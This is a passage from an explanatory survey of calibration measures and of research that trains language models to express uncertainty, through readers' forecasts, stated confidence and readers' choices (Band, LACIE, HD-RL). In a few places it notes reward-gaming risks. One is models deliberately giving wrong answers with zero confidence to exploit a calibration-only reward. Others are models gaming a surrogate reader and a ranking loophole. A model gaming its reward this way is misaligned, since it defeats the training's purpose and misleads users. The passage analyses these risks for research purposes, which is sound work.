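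If the forecasts fail the test, an algorithm finds the division with the largest mismatch, shifts the forecasts in each group by their average error, and repeats. Zhao and colleagues tried this on a classifier that assigns skin lesions to seven categories. Before the correction, a hospital choosing whether to treat generally lost much more than the predictions had led it to expect. Afterwards, its real loss nearly matched the expected loss. The correction also narrowed the gap between expected and real loss on 500 randomly generated loss functions, but it reduced the real loss only slightly, which means decisions improved little.

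### How much miscalibration costs

Real forecasts are rarely perfectly calibrated, so a grader needs to know how much the remaining error can harm decisions. A forecast with a good Brier score can still lead readers to decide badly. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, describe events that happen half the time and a forecaster who always says 0 or 1 and is right in 80% of cases. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 for a constant forecast of 50%. Suppose readers can buy a bet that costs 0.1 and pays 1 if the event happens. Readers who trust the forecaster buy only when the forecast is 1, and earn an average of 0.35 per case. Readers who believe the constant 50% buy every time and earn 0.40. No single bounded proper score prevents this reversal for all decisions.

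Kleinberg and colleagues therefore compare payoffs directly. Their U-calibration error is the most that a person could lose, on average, by trusting the forecasts instead of always using the overall frequency of the event, in any decision whose payoffs stay within fixed limits. If the limits are 0 and 1, this loss is at most twice the ECE. Calibrated forecasts have an ECE of zero, so readers who trust them do at least as well, on average, as they would with the overall frequency.

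On a yes/no question, a grader can bound the worst loss over all decisions with bounded payoffs by checking only simple choices between two actions, each with its own threshold. Every such decision is equivalent to a weighted mixture of these choices, and the worst loss over the choices is at least half the worst loss over all the decisions.

U-calibration error can be low when ECE is high. Changing the blanket hedge's 70% to 70.001% for right answers and 69.999% for wrong ones raised its ECE to about 0.42 but left its U-calibration error at zero, because trusting the altered forecasts is never worse than believing 70% throughout.

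The 0.4/0.6 forecasts also have a U-calibration error of zero. A reader who always believes 50% would buy the 0.3 bet every time too and earn the same 0.20. Someone reading the forecasts could have earned 0.25 by learning how often the event happens after a forecast of 0.4, but U-calibration does not count this missed gain.

Hu and Wu's Calibration Decision Loss (CDL) includes it. For a single decision, they take the rise in average payoff from replacing each forecast with the frequency that goes with it. This is 0 for the bet at 0.5 and 0.05 for the bet at 0.3. CDL is the largest such rise over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1:

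CDL = the maximum over payoff functions of E[payoff from acting on corrected forecasts − payoff from acting on the original forecasts].

For the 0.4/0.6 forecasts, CDL is 0.2. The loss comes close to this when a reader can bet on the event, bet against it, or take a guaranteed 0.61. A winning bet pays 1 and a losing bet pays nothing. A reader who trusts the forecasts thinks the better bet has a 60% chance of winning in every case, so they always take the guaranteed amount. But the better bet actually wins 80% of the time, so the reader gives up 0.19 per case on average. As the guaranteed amount falls towards 0.60, this loss approaches 0.2.

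Murphy's calibration error, the average squared gap between belief and frequency, is the cost of miscalibration for one particular decision. The action is to report a probability, and the payoff is 1 minus the Brier score. Since CDL is the maximum over all decisions, it can't be lower than Murphy's calibration error, which in turn is at least the square of the ECE. Together with the earlier upper limit, this gives

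ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE.

The range is wide because a miscalibrated forecast changes a decision only if the threshold lies between the forecast and the true frequency. If a forecast is always 50% but the event happens 55% of the time, a reader who has to pick a side and picks "no" wins 45% of the time instead of 55%, a loss of 0.10. If forecasts are instead spread evenly from 5% to 100% and are all 5 points too high, only a few are close enough to any given threshold to cause a mistake, and Gopalan and Hu's bound puts CDL below 0.003. The ECE is 0.05 in both cases, so it is a poor guide to the harm to decisions.

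The difference also affects how well a forecaster can do when an adversary picks the outcomes of a sequence of events. Hu and Wu designed a procedure whose CDL after T forecasts is at most on the order of log T/√T. No procedure can guarantee that ECE will fall that fast.

### Estimating the cost from data

CDL is hard to measure from data. If a forecast of 71.3% occurs only once, its observed frequency is either 0% or 100%. Correcting every forecast to its observed frequency would then look very valuable, even if the forecasts were perfect. Gopalan and colleagues show that, for this reason, no finite sample is guaranteed to give even a rough estimate of CDL. ECE has the same weakness, and putting forecasts into bins doesn't really fix it. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* points out that no choice of bins can both average out the noise and keep enough detail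 to locate the errors.

Gopalan and colleagues propose counting only corrections that preserve order, so that a higher forecast never ends up below a lower one. They show that this restriction makes the loss measurable. The number of cases needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as many cases. The restriction seems reasonable for readers' forecasts, since answers that readers believe more strongly should usually be right more often.

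It doesn't help to require smooth corrections, where similar forecasts get similar corrections. If the corrected forecasts all lie very close to a decision threshold, small, smooth changes can push them above or below it in almost any pattern. Smooth corrections can therefore fit noise in the decisions nearly as freely as unrestricted ones.

Pool Adjacent Violators, an old method, finds a good order-preserving correction. It sorts the forecasts and calculates how often the answers at each forecast were right, then merges neighbouring groups whenever the higher forecast has the lower frequency. Suppose readers gave three equally large groups of answers a 60%, 70% and 80% chance of being right, and the groups were right 50%, 75% and 65% of the time. The method merges the last two groups, so the corrected forecasts are 50%, 70% and 70%. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, with enough data, this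 one correction does almost as well for every decision as the best order-preserving correction chosen for that decision alone. A grader can therefore correct readers' forecasts once, without knowing which decisions the readers will face.

Order-preserving corrections may still miss some of the harm. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) aims for a measure that limits the harm to any decision maker and that a grader can estimate from a small sample.

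Gopalan and Hu note that CDL is also as sensitive to tiny changes as ECE. With the altered blanket hedge, a reader whose threshold is 69.99% acts on every answer, although a correction would separate all the right answers from the wrong ones. The alteration raises CDL from 0 to at least 0.21 but changes almost no reader's decisions.

### Where the guarantees stop

All these guarantees hold only on average over a set of cases. Zhao and colleagues warn that a medical provider can't use them to promise an individual patient a low expected loss. They also may not hold for a given group of readers. In the running example, the blanket hedge is perfectly calibrated over all 100 answers. At L = 2 the threshold is about 67%, so readers who are 70% sure act on every answer and gain 0.10 per answer on average. A reader whose questions all come from the weaker half, where only 50% of answers are right,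 loses an average of 0.50 per answer. Multicalibration, a stronger property, requires forecasts to be calibrated within each of many groups, but someone has to choose the groups, and checking them takes more data.

The no-regret guarantee also assumes that readers choose the action with the highest expected payoff. At L = 3 the threshold for acting is 75%, but a nervous reader might act only when more than 95% sure. This reader acts on none of the graded style's answers and earns nothing, while acting on the stronger half would have earned 0.30 per answer, averaged over all answers. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* shows that calibrated forecasts still correctly predict the average payoff of any rule based on them, including a bad one.

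A calibrated forecast can still be uninformative, like the blanket hedge. Decision calibration doesn't rule this out, so Zhao and colleagues also require that their correction not worsen the squared error. A miscalibrated forecast can even earn a reader more than a calibrated one. When the bet costs 0.5, a reader who trusts the 0.4/0.6 forecasts earns 0.15 per case, while one who trusts a perfectly calibrated forecast that is always 0.5 earns nothing.

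## Can a model be trained on its readers' forecasts?

The decision guarantees for calibrated forecasts also cover the forecasts that readers form from an AI answer, so a developer who wants readers to have those guarantees could train the model on its readers' forecasts. Band and colleagues did this for paragraph-length answers in 2024, and theirs is the founding paper on the question. They used Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023 that is now several generations old, so their method matters more today than their scores.

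They considered rewarding the model based on the real payoffs of readers' decisions, but judged it too difficult to follow each reader from the text to a decision and its outcome. Scoring a reader's forecast requires only a question with a known answer.

### Calibrated for which reader?

Band and colleagues call a model linguistically calibrated for a particular reader if that reader's forecasts, formed from the model's texts, are calibrated. For the reader's top answer, the condition is

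P(top answer is right | reader gives it probability β) = β, for every β.

The definition also has stricter versions, which use classwise or distribution calibration instead and so cover more decisions.

If a model writes "probably" before claims that are right 60% of the time, it is calibrated for a reader who takes the word to mean 60% but not for one who takes it to mean 80%. A model can also count as calibrated when readers ignore its wording. A reader who knows that 70% of the model's answers are right, and so gives each one a 70% chance of being right, is calibrated whatever the model writes. Training therefore needs a score, such as a proper scoring rule, that rewards informative text as well as calibration.

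### Teaching the model to hedge

In reinforcement learning, a model writes texts, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to write texts like those that earned high rewards. This works poorly if the model almost never produces the desired behaviour by itself. Band and colleagues therefore began with summary distillation, which gives the model some ability to state its confidence.

The researchers took trivia questions from TriviaQA and had Claude 2 turn each one into a request for a paragraph about its subject. Llama 2 wrote eight paragraphs for each request. Claude then summarized the eight in a single paragraph, giving each claim a confidence that reflected how many of them had made it. If most of the paragraphs named the band Alt-J and a few named Blur, the summary would call Alt-J very likely and give Blur a small chance. The researchers then trained Llama 2 on 10,000 requests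 and their summaries to write such a paragraph in one attempt.

At this stage, the model's confidence comes from its own consistency. If it makes the same mistake in all eight paragraphs, it learns to state the mistake with certainty. The reinforcement learning that follows can correct this, because its reward depends on the true answer.

### Rewarding the reader's forecast

The reward is the log score of the reader's forecast, here with higher values better:

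reward = ln(probability the reader gives to the true answer).

One of the published samples answers a request about what Hiram Percy Maxim, who invented the car muffler, invented for guns. The trained model wrote "I estimate there is a 50% chance he invented the Maxim gun" and gave 25% each to the silencer and the machine gun. The right answer is the silencer. A reader who adopts these numbers gives it 25%, for a reward of ln 0.25 = −1.39. (The three options aren't really separate, since the Maxim gun was a machine gun.)

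For comparison, Band and colleagues trained a second copy of Llama 2 to be factually correct, with no reward for expressing doubt. This copy stated flatly that Maxim invented the Maxim machine gun. Its readers would give the true answer, the silencer, zero probability, and the log score would be minus infinity. In training, Band and colleagues treat any probability for the true answer below 0.0001 as 0.0001, so the score cannot fall below −9.2. The large difference between −1.39 and −9.2 strongly rewards a model for mentioning alternatives, even those to which it assigns a low probability.

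Exaggeration also lowers the average score. If the three options really had chances of 50%, 25% and 25%, stating those chances would score −1.04 on average, while claiming 90% for the first and 5% for each of the others would score −1.55.

### A stand-in for the reader

The training used 40,000 questions, too many for people to read the texts and make forecasts. Calling Claude for every forecast would also have been slow and expensive. Band and colleagues therefore had Claude make forecasts from texts on a separate set of 20,000 questions, then trained two small models to imitate it. One extracts the candidate answers and the other assigns them probabilities. They call this pair the surrogate reader.

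The surrogate's probabilities may add up to more than 100%, so the reward includes a normalization penalty:

reward = ln(probability of the true answer) − λ × |1 − total probability|.

The weight λ has to be large enough that inflating the probabilities lowers the average reward. Suppose the true chances are 70% for answer A and 30% for answer B. With λ = 0.5, a text that leads the surrogate to give A 100% and B 60% would get an average reward of −0.45, higher than the −0.61 for the true chances. With λ = 5, the value that Band and colleagues used, the same text would get −3.15.

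The turning point is at λ = 1. Multiplying all the probabilities by a factor Z above 1 raises the log score by ln Z and costs λ(Z − 1). For a very small inflation, ln Z is almost equal to Z − 1, so any λ below 1 makes the inflation profitable. If λ is greater than 1, the cost always exceeds the gain, and the rule is strictly proper. (Exactly 1 would also work, because ln Z is always less than Z − 1 when Z is above 1, but the published proof assumes a larger weight.)

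A model could also learn to write texts that score well with the surrogate without helping other readers. To discourage this, Band and colleagues penalized the model for moving too far from the version that summary distillation had produced. They also added 5 to every reward. This doesn't change which text has the highest reward, but they found that it reduced gaming of the score.

### An assumption about the answer

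The theory behind the method assumes that, given the question, the true answer is statistically independent of the request and the text, so the best forecast depends only on the question. Trivia fits this assumption well because the question determines the answer, and no text can add information about it. The best forecast then assigns 100% probability to the true answer, and the log score rewards the model both for having more accurate information and for accurately conveying its uncertainty.

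The example of the doctor with the clinical note fits the assumption less well. "What is the patient's condition?" has different answers for different patients, and a note that lists symptoms helps tell those patients apart. The assumption holds only if the question contains everything relevant in the patient's record. Without the assumption, calibration can still support the decision guarantees, since it compares forecasts with answers over the actual combinations of question, text and answer. But the best forecast then depends on the text as well as the question.

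### Results

The table compares the two trained copies of Llama 2. Except in the second row, Claude does the reading.

| Test | Factuality training: accuracy | Factuality training: ECE | Reader-forecast training: accuracy | Reader-forecast training: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.3% | 0.367 | 64.7% | 0.108 |
| TriviaQA, human readers | 59.6% | 0.404 | 60.1% | 0.116 |
| Jeopardy | 64.1% | 0.359 | 65.7% | 0.088 |
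| SciQ (school and college science) | 56.1% | 0.439 | 56.9% | 0.213 |
| BioASQ (biomedical research) | 38.0% | 0.620 | 38.9% | 0.342 |
| Biographies, by claim | 39.9% | 0.601 | 46.8% | 0.266 |

On TriviaQA, both stages of training helped. The untrained model, shown eight example summaries, had a reader ECE of 0.257. Summary distillation lowered it to 0.166, and reinforcement learning lowered it to 0.108 while raising accuracy from 61.0% to 64.7%. With human readers, reinforcement learning lowered ECE from 0.163 to 0.116, but the 95% intervals overlap slightly.

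Band and colleagues also tested a method that takes more computation, in which Llama 2 writes eight paragraphs for every new question and Claude summarizes them. This method had an ECE of 0.112 and an accuracy of 63.7%. The trained model did about as well with a single paragraph and no summary from Claude.

The model had trained only on trivia, and its calibration was much worse on specialized subjects. On BioASQ, confidence and accuracy differed by an average of 34 percentage points. In one sample, about the enzymes needed to activate a protein complex called mTORC1, the text gave 70% to mTORC1 itself and only 10% to the right answer, Rag GTPases. A reader who trusted these numbers would be misled, even though the text looks carefully hedged.

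The biography test is slightly different because no reader has a later question to answer. Claude divided biographies of 500 people into claims, checked them against Wikipedia and assigned each a confidence. It took percentages directly from the text and converted words using a list from a 1990 study, in which "likely" means 75% and "possible" means 30%. This applies the older comparison of wording with accuracy to every claim. Accuracy is higher partly because the hedging models, according to Band and colleagues, make more claims that are less precise but still correct.

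### How the human readers were tested

The similar results for Claude and people are weaker evidence than they appear. For each text, the human readers saw the question and its true answer, so they never had to predict something they didn't know. They reported the highest probability that the text supported for any answer, and whether that answer was correct. Their instructions told them to take the text literally and gave examples with numerical confidences. The test therefore measures whether people can extract a probability from a paragraph, which is easier than deciding how much to believe it.

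The readers were also a selected group. Of 117 people who took a screening test, 32 gave the expected response. These 32 took a second test of about an hour, and the best 15 went on to the main study. Band and colleagues later removed five of the 15, along with their labels, because their agreement with Claude had dropped sharply. Agreement with Claude among the remaining ten is therefore higher than it would be among ordinary readers.

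Even so, people agreed only moderately with Claude. The remaining readers judged texts for 1,008 questions. On the final model's texts, their confidence had a correlation of 0.63 with Claude's. The correlation between people who had read the same text was 0.89, but only about 5% of the sample was read by two people. On whether the top answer was correct, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.74 between people and Claude and 0.85 between people. Claude seems to be a usable substitute for the average literal reader, but less reliable for predicting how a person will interpret a particular paragraph.

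Most of the hedges in these texts were percentages or other fairly unambiguous statements, which Band and colleagues list as a limitation. The correlation of 0.63 came from these texts, so agreement could be lower for vaguer hedges such as "I suspect" or "it seems".

All the readers, simulated and human, also had to ignore what they already knew, because Band and colleagues wanted to study users who rely heavily on the model. But a doctor reading a clinical note also uses their own medical knowledge. The test therefore overstates the harm of a confident mistake that the doctor would have corrected, and it can also overstate the benefit of a hedge that tells the doctor nothing new.

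### Trained on one score, tested on another

The training used a strictly proper score, but the main comparison used ECE. Band and colleagues set the reader's confidence to 100% for the factuality-trained model because its texts contained no hedges. This makes its ECE equal to its error rate. In the table, its accuracy is 63.3% and its ECE is 0.367. Human readers, who were free to give other values, produced almost exactly the same ECE.

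This makes the baseline easy to beat. If "answers like this are right 63% of the time" were added to every paragraph from the factuality-trained model, readers who believed it would have an ECE near zero on TriviaQA, lower than the 0.108 reached after two stages of training. But the added sentence would be the blanket hedge from the running example, and it wouldn't help readers tell which answers to trust.

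In the trained model's reliability diagrams, confidence varies widely and accuracy rises with it, so the model had not learned to hedge every answer equally. But Band and colleagues report no Brier score or resolution, so it is hard to tell how much readers gained. They also used ECE to pick the final model. Of the five versions from the training run with the highest rewards, they chose the one with the lowest ECE on 1,000 further questions.

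The comparison with GPT-4 is also missing the readers' resolution. Without hedges, GPT-4 was right 78% of the time on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, so its reader ECE was 0.220, about twice that of the trained Llama 2. Readers who are 100% sure of GPT-4's answers have a Brier score of 0.22. Readers of the Llama 2 texts would score 0.228 if they were perfectly calibrated but couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones. Whether they did better than GPT-4's readers depends on their resolution.

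None of the tests involved a decision. The tests used trivia questions in place of the questions people face when choosing a treatment or a restaurant, and Band and colleagues suggest that future work build a more representative set. They use reader ECE as a proxy for decision quality, but calibrated confidence in the top answer is enough only for choosing between using that answer and saying "I don't know".

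### Rewarding the stated number

Most later work trains the model without a reader. The model states a probability along with its answer, and the reward compares that probability with whether the answer is right.

*Beyond Binary Rewards*, from a group at MIT, gives the model one point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier score of its stated confidence. Chandak and colleagues use the same score for open-ended forecasts. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p as its confidence, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This increases with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

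The reward needs the point for correctness because the Brier score alone would give a perfect grade to an absurd answer with 0% confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* warns that training for calibration alone may lead models, particularly larger ones, to deliberately give wrong answers with 0% confidence.

Adding one point for a correct answer is enough to stop deliberately wrong answers from scoring better under the Brier score, but not under the log score. With the log score, a model that honestly reports a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence gets 0. The wrong answer scores better on average whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* therefore restricts its theorem to scores with a limited penalty. Its experiments also tried rewards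 that can favor deliberately wrong answers, but *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) points out that they gave no concrete evidence of models exploiting this when the training rewarded correctness and calibration together.

Band and colleagues' method doesn't have this loophole, although it uses the log score. Their reward depends on the probability the reader gives to the true answer, so a text that presents an absurd answer gets no reward for expressing no confidence in it.

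In the main experiment of *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Qwen2.5-7B answered HotpotQA questions, which require several facts. The researchers had removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from many of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. Training on correctness alone gave an accuracy of 63.0% and an ECE of 0.37, while the combined reward gave 62.1% and 0.03. The combined reward also lowered the Brier score from 0.37 to 0.21. A model with the same accuracy that always reported 62.1% confidence would have scored about 0.235, so most of the improvement came from removing overconfidence and a smaller part from separating good answers from bad ones.

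On six other sets of questions, the average ECE was 0.21, better than the 0.46 for correctness training but still high. The model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers when asked the same question repeatedly. The reward scores each answer separately, so it doesn't directly train the model to keep its total confidence in competing answers within 100%. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) builds on this work by training models to reason about a distribution of answers, which is closer to a reader's full forecast.

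The Brier reward can also be interpreted as an average over readers. In the running example, acting on a right answer gains 1 and acting on a wrong one loses L. Dividing both by 1 + L turns them into a gain of 1 − t and a loss of t, where t is the decision threshold. A reader who believes the stated probability p acts whenever t is below p. If thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average payoff is

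p − p²/2 for a right answer and −p²/2 for a wrong one.

Doubling this gives exactly the reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) obtains its reward this way. The argument depends on readers taking the number at face value.

### Numbers in longer answers

*LoVeC*, which appeared at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026, extends stated confidence scores to long answers. The model adds a score from 0 to 10 after every sentence it writes. A fact-checking model uses web pages or Wikipedia articles to score how true each sentence is on the same scale. The reward is based on the log score and is highest when the model's number matches the fact-checker's.

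*LoVeC* trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on descriptions of people, places and other subjects that users had asked chatbots about. On new subjects from the same collection, Llama's Brier score was 0.060 after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.089 for a version that had only imitated examples. The untrained Llama, when asked for scores, had a slightly better calibration error than the trained model, 0.060 against 0.082. But like the blanket hedge, its scores gave little information about which of its sentences were true. Their rank correlation with the truth was only 0.09, compared with 0.63 after training.

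A false sentence with a score of 0 earns the full confidence reward, which could encourage the model to write nonsense and score it 0. *LoVeC* adds rewards for informative and well-formatted answers, and finds that accuracy and length stayed about the same.

*LoVeC* leaves Band and colleagues out of its comparison, arguing that hedges in natural language don't suit automatic scoring. But Band and colleagues scored theirs automatically, with Claude as the reader, so a direct comparison was possible. Without one, the published results don't show which method works better. The ECE of 0.03 in *Beyond Binary Rewards* and the reader ECE of 0.108 in Band and colleagues come from different models and questions, and only the second includes a reader.

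In *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), the model states its confidence in each claim separately and can then leave doubtful claims out of the final answer.

### What each reward can detect

Rewarding a model based on the confidence number it states is precise and takes little compute. It doesn't require simulating a reader, so the model being trained has no surrogate reader to exploit. A program can also use the numbers, for instance to hide every sentence whose stated confidence is below a chosen threshold.

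But such a reward ignores the rest of the wording. A model that argues forcefully and in detail for a wrong answer and adds "confidence: 40%" gets the same reward as one that states the same answer plainly with the same number, though a reader may believe the first much more. In principle, a reward based on the reader's forecast would differ between the two cases. It can also cover questions that depend on several sentences or for which the text offers several possible answers.

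In practice, a reader-based reward can capture only what the surrogate reader has learned to notice. Band and colleagues used texts full of percentages to train their surrogate to imitate Claude, which was told to ignore what it knew about the answer. When a reader copies a "70%" from the text, its forecast is the same as the stated confidence. Their experiment therefore provides little evidence about readers who react to tone, detail or vague words, where such a reward should help most.

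Some newer work deals with vague words but doesn't train on readers' forecasts. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B to express its confidence in words. The paper used the average of several people's readings as the correct meaning of each hedge, a choice it describes as poor because those readings differ so much.

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, preserve the differences between readers by describing each hedge as a distribution of the probabilities they might take from it, with a mean and a measure of how closely readers agree. Their system estimates how confident an answer sounds, corrects that estimate using past accuracy, looks up hedges that convey the corrected level, and has a language model rewrite the answer with them. In tests on five open models, including GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B,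 the system reduced calibration error by up to 58%.

The correction is a smooth curve that usually keeps the answers in the same order of confidence. If a model sounds equally sure of its good and bad answers, correcting the tone can't separate them. The system can also start from other signals, such as how often the model repeats an answer when asked again, and these could add the missing information. As in most of this research, language models stood in for human readers.

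As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of Band and colleagues' full method on a newer model. It is therefore unclear how much a reader-based reward would add for current models, which can answer far more questions correctly and can state a probability when asked. A useful replication would compare the reader-based reward with a reward based on the model's stated probability, using the same model and questions, and report the Brier score of human readers who hadn't seen the correct answers.

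## Can a model be trained on its readers' choices?

Band and colleagues scored readers' forecasts because they thought it too difficult to track each reader's decision and its outcome. Tracking these is much easier when the researchers set the decision and know the right answer. In 2024, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues built LACIE, which is trained on a simulated reader's decisions to accept or reject answers to trivia questions. For *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Shu, Guo and colleagues collected more than 21,000 choices from real people to train a system called HD-RL.

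### Accepting or rejecting an answer

LACIE's training data come from a game between two copies of Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023. One copy, the speaker, answers a trivia question in a sentence or two and expresses its confidence. The other, the listener, decides whether to accept the answer. LACIE instructs the listener to pretend to know nothing about the world and to judge only how confident the answer sounds.

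The instructions alone didn't work, because the listener accepted most of the answers that the same model had written. So the researchers had a program replace the answer with a placeholder. For example, when the text is "I'm certain that John Milton wrote it", the listener sees the certainty but not the name.

The speaker wrote ten responses to each of 10,000 questions. The listener gave each response a probability of acceptance, and any response above 0.66 counted as accepted. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues ranked the possible outcomes as follows:

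- Best (a tie): the listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one.
- Middle: the listener rejects a right answer.
- Worst: the listener accepts a wrong answer.

The training used 13,785 pairs of responses, with one response in each pair ranked above the other. Direct preference optimization, the training method, makes the speaker more likely to write the higher-ranked response and less likely to write the other. The rankings show which outcome in a pair is better, but not by how much.

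### The threshold behind the ranking

The ranking still favours some decision thresholds over others. Let u be the payoff for either of the best outcomes, m the payoff for rejecting a right answer and w the payoff for accepting a wrong one, so that u > m > w. A reader who believes an answer with probability p expects

pu + (1 − p)w from accepting it, and

pm + (1 − p)u from rejecting it.

Accepting is better when p(u − m) > (1 − p)(u − w), which means

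p > (u − w) / [(u − w) + (u − m)].

Since w is lower than m, u − w is larger than u − m, so the threshold is above 50%. In the running example, this means that an error loses more than a success gains (L > 1). The ranking doesn't determine L any further. The threshold is close to 50% if rejecting a right answer is almost as bad as accepting a wrong one, and close to 100% if rejecting a right answer does hardly any harm.

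The value of 0.66 fits this range, but it is the median of the listener's probabilities in the training data and isn't based on any estimate of harm. The listener therefore accepts about half of the responses. If it had given every response a lower probability but kept them in the same order, the median would also have fallen, and the listener would have accepted the same half.

The people who later tested LACIE had another threshold. They gained 1 point for accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one, lost 1 point for accepting a wrong answer, and lost half a point for rejecting a right one. With these values, the formula gives a threshold of 2/3.5, or about 57%. But their instructions also told them to reject answers they thought were less than 50% likely to be right. Someone who was 55% sure of an answer would score better on average by rejecting it, while the instruction suggests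 accepting it. Their pay didn't depend on the points, so it's unclear which threshold they used.

### What LACIE changed

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and tested them on new trivia questions with the same simulated listener. They measured AUROC, the chance that the listener gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the versions without chat training, the average AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.75. Models trained only to prefer right answers reached 0.62, so about two thirds of the gain came from including the listener in training. The average calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.20 to 0.13.

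The models also became much more likely to reply that they didn't know. On average, the share of unanswered questions rose from 9% to 31%, although every training response contained an answer. This happened mostly on hard questions. The original Mistral was right on 33% of the questions that its trained version declined to answer and on 62% of the others. But Mistral's accuracy over all questions fell from 55% to 45%. The ECE leaves out unanswered questions, so part of its improvement may come from dropping hard ones.

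The ranking has a loophole like the one in rewards for stated confidence, because a wrong answer that the listener rejects ranks as high as a right answer that it accepts. In some training pairs, a doubtful wrong answer even ranks above a doubtful right one. Mistral doesn't seem to have exploited the loophole, since its accuracy on the questions it answered stayed at about 60%.

The test with people used 100 questions, half of which the original Mistral had answered correctly. Five annotators accepted or rejected answers from the original Mistral and the LACIE version. The table leaves out questions whose answers the annotators already knew.

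| People's choices | Original Mistral | After LACIE |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer | 31 | 30 |
| Rejected a right answer | 6 | 7 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 32 | 17 |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 10 | 24 |

After the model was trained, people accepted 47% fewer wrong answers and almost as many right ones as before. With the payoffs of the running example, their total would be 31 − 32L before training and 30 − 17L after it. At L = 1, the total rises from −1 to 13. At L = 2, the total after training is −4, so they would have done slightly better by rejecting every answer. They might have been more selective if they had known that the penalty for accepting a wrong answer was that high.

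The test was small, and different annotators saw the two versions of each answer, so some of the difference could have come from the annotators. The improvement also came partly from signals other than hedges, because the trained model had learned to sound authoritative when it was right.

### Collecting choices from people

HD-RL trains a model to write explanations instead of hedges, but the reward still depends on what readers choose. Participants read a short social-media post and decide whether a person or an AI wrote it. A list of hints below the post, each starting with "Look for", points out features of the writing without giving a verdict.

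Shu and colleagues took 2,260 Reddit posts from before the release of ChatGPT and had GPT-5.4 write an AI version of each. They collected readers' choices on 2,712 of these texts. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 wrote hints for each text, and the researchers kept the two most different sets. Over four months, 2,452 unpaid volunteers made 21,263 choices about whether a text was human or AI, about four for each combination of text and hints. The volunteers were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. They recognized 61.2% of the human texts but only 41.2% of the AI texts.

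During reinforcement learning, the model writes hints that nobody has seen, so Shu and colleagues used a decision simulator to predict people's choices. In the simulator, the open model Qwen 3.6 27B processes the text and the hints. Five small networks then use its internal state to estimate the probability that a person would answer "AI", and the simulator averages the five estimates.

On texts held back from its training, the simulator had an average log loss of 0.57 (lower is better). A version given only the text scored 0.67, and always predicting 50% would score 0.69, so the simulator had learned something about the effect of the hints. Given two sets of hints for the same text, it picked the one that had led to more correct choices in 64.1% of comparisons, with ties counting as half. This rose to 72.4% when people's accuracy with the two sets differed by at least 25 percentage points.

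### Rewarding the predicted choice

The researchers then trained another copy of Qwen 3.6 to write the hints. For each text it wrote eight sets, and each set earned

reward = ln(predicted probability that a person chooses correctly),

minus small penalties for length and for moving too far from the original model.

This looks like the reward that Band and colleagues used, but the probability here is the share of readers who choose correctly, while theirs is a reader's degree of belief in the true answer. If every reader is 60% sure of the right answer and picks it, the share is 100% even though each reader's belief is 60%.

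The logarithm also affects what the model should do when it is unsure. Suppose that 70% of posts with certain features come from an AI, and that the hints can lead any share s of readers to answer "AI". The average reward is

0.7 ln s + 0.3 ln(1 − s),

which is highest at s = 0.7. Readers would then be right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. If the hints led everyone to answer "AI", readers would be right 70% of the time. A rule that encourages honest forecasts can therefore lower the accuracy of choices when the model applies it to the share of readers. Shu and colleagues list the log reward as a limitation, because it penalizes low probabilities more heavily than their actual goal does, and they suggest comparing it with a reward equal to the predicted accuracy.

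### Comparing seven kinds of help

Shu and colleagues tested the hints on 678 new texts with 1,277 people, who made 14,789 choices. Each person saw only one kind of hint, or none. The accuracies in the table are estimates from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and between texts.

| What readers saw | People | Accuracy | On human texts | On AI texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
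| HD-RL, trained on people's choices | 325 | 63.8% | 66.7% | 60.8% |
| Hints trained on a language model's choices | 350 | 55.2% | 61.9% | 48.3% |
| Hints from a model trained to give correct verdicts | 326 | 54.7% | 61.1% | 48.2% |
| Hints trained on people's preferences | 97 | 54.0% | 62.9% | 44.9% |
| Hints from an untrained model with examples of good and bad hints | 38 | 53.1% | 63.3% | 42.6% |
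| Hints from an untrained model | 60 | 51.2% | 59.9% | 42.4% |
| Text only | 81 | 50.2% | 55.0% | 45.4% |

The model trained to give correct verdicts was right 85.6% of the time by itself, but readers of its hints were right only 54.7% of the time. The preference-trained model learned from 18,891 comparisons in which people picked the explanation they liked better. People's preferences were a poor guide to usefulness. In a separate check, they preferred this model's hints to the original ones 62.2% of the time, but their choices were hardly any better.

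HD-RL's advantage was largest on AI texts. In one of these texts, the writer is "pumped but pretty nervous too" about a new job. A hint can describe this phrase as informal and emotional, which suggests a human author, or as a neat contrast, which suggests an AI. GPT-5.4 judged that 81.4% of HD-RL's hints for AI texts suggested an AI author, compared with less than 40% for every other kind of hint. HD-RL seems to have learned to convey a verdict through its choice of features.

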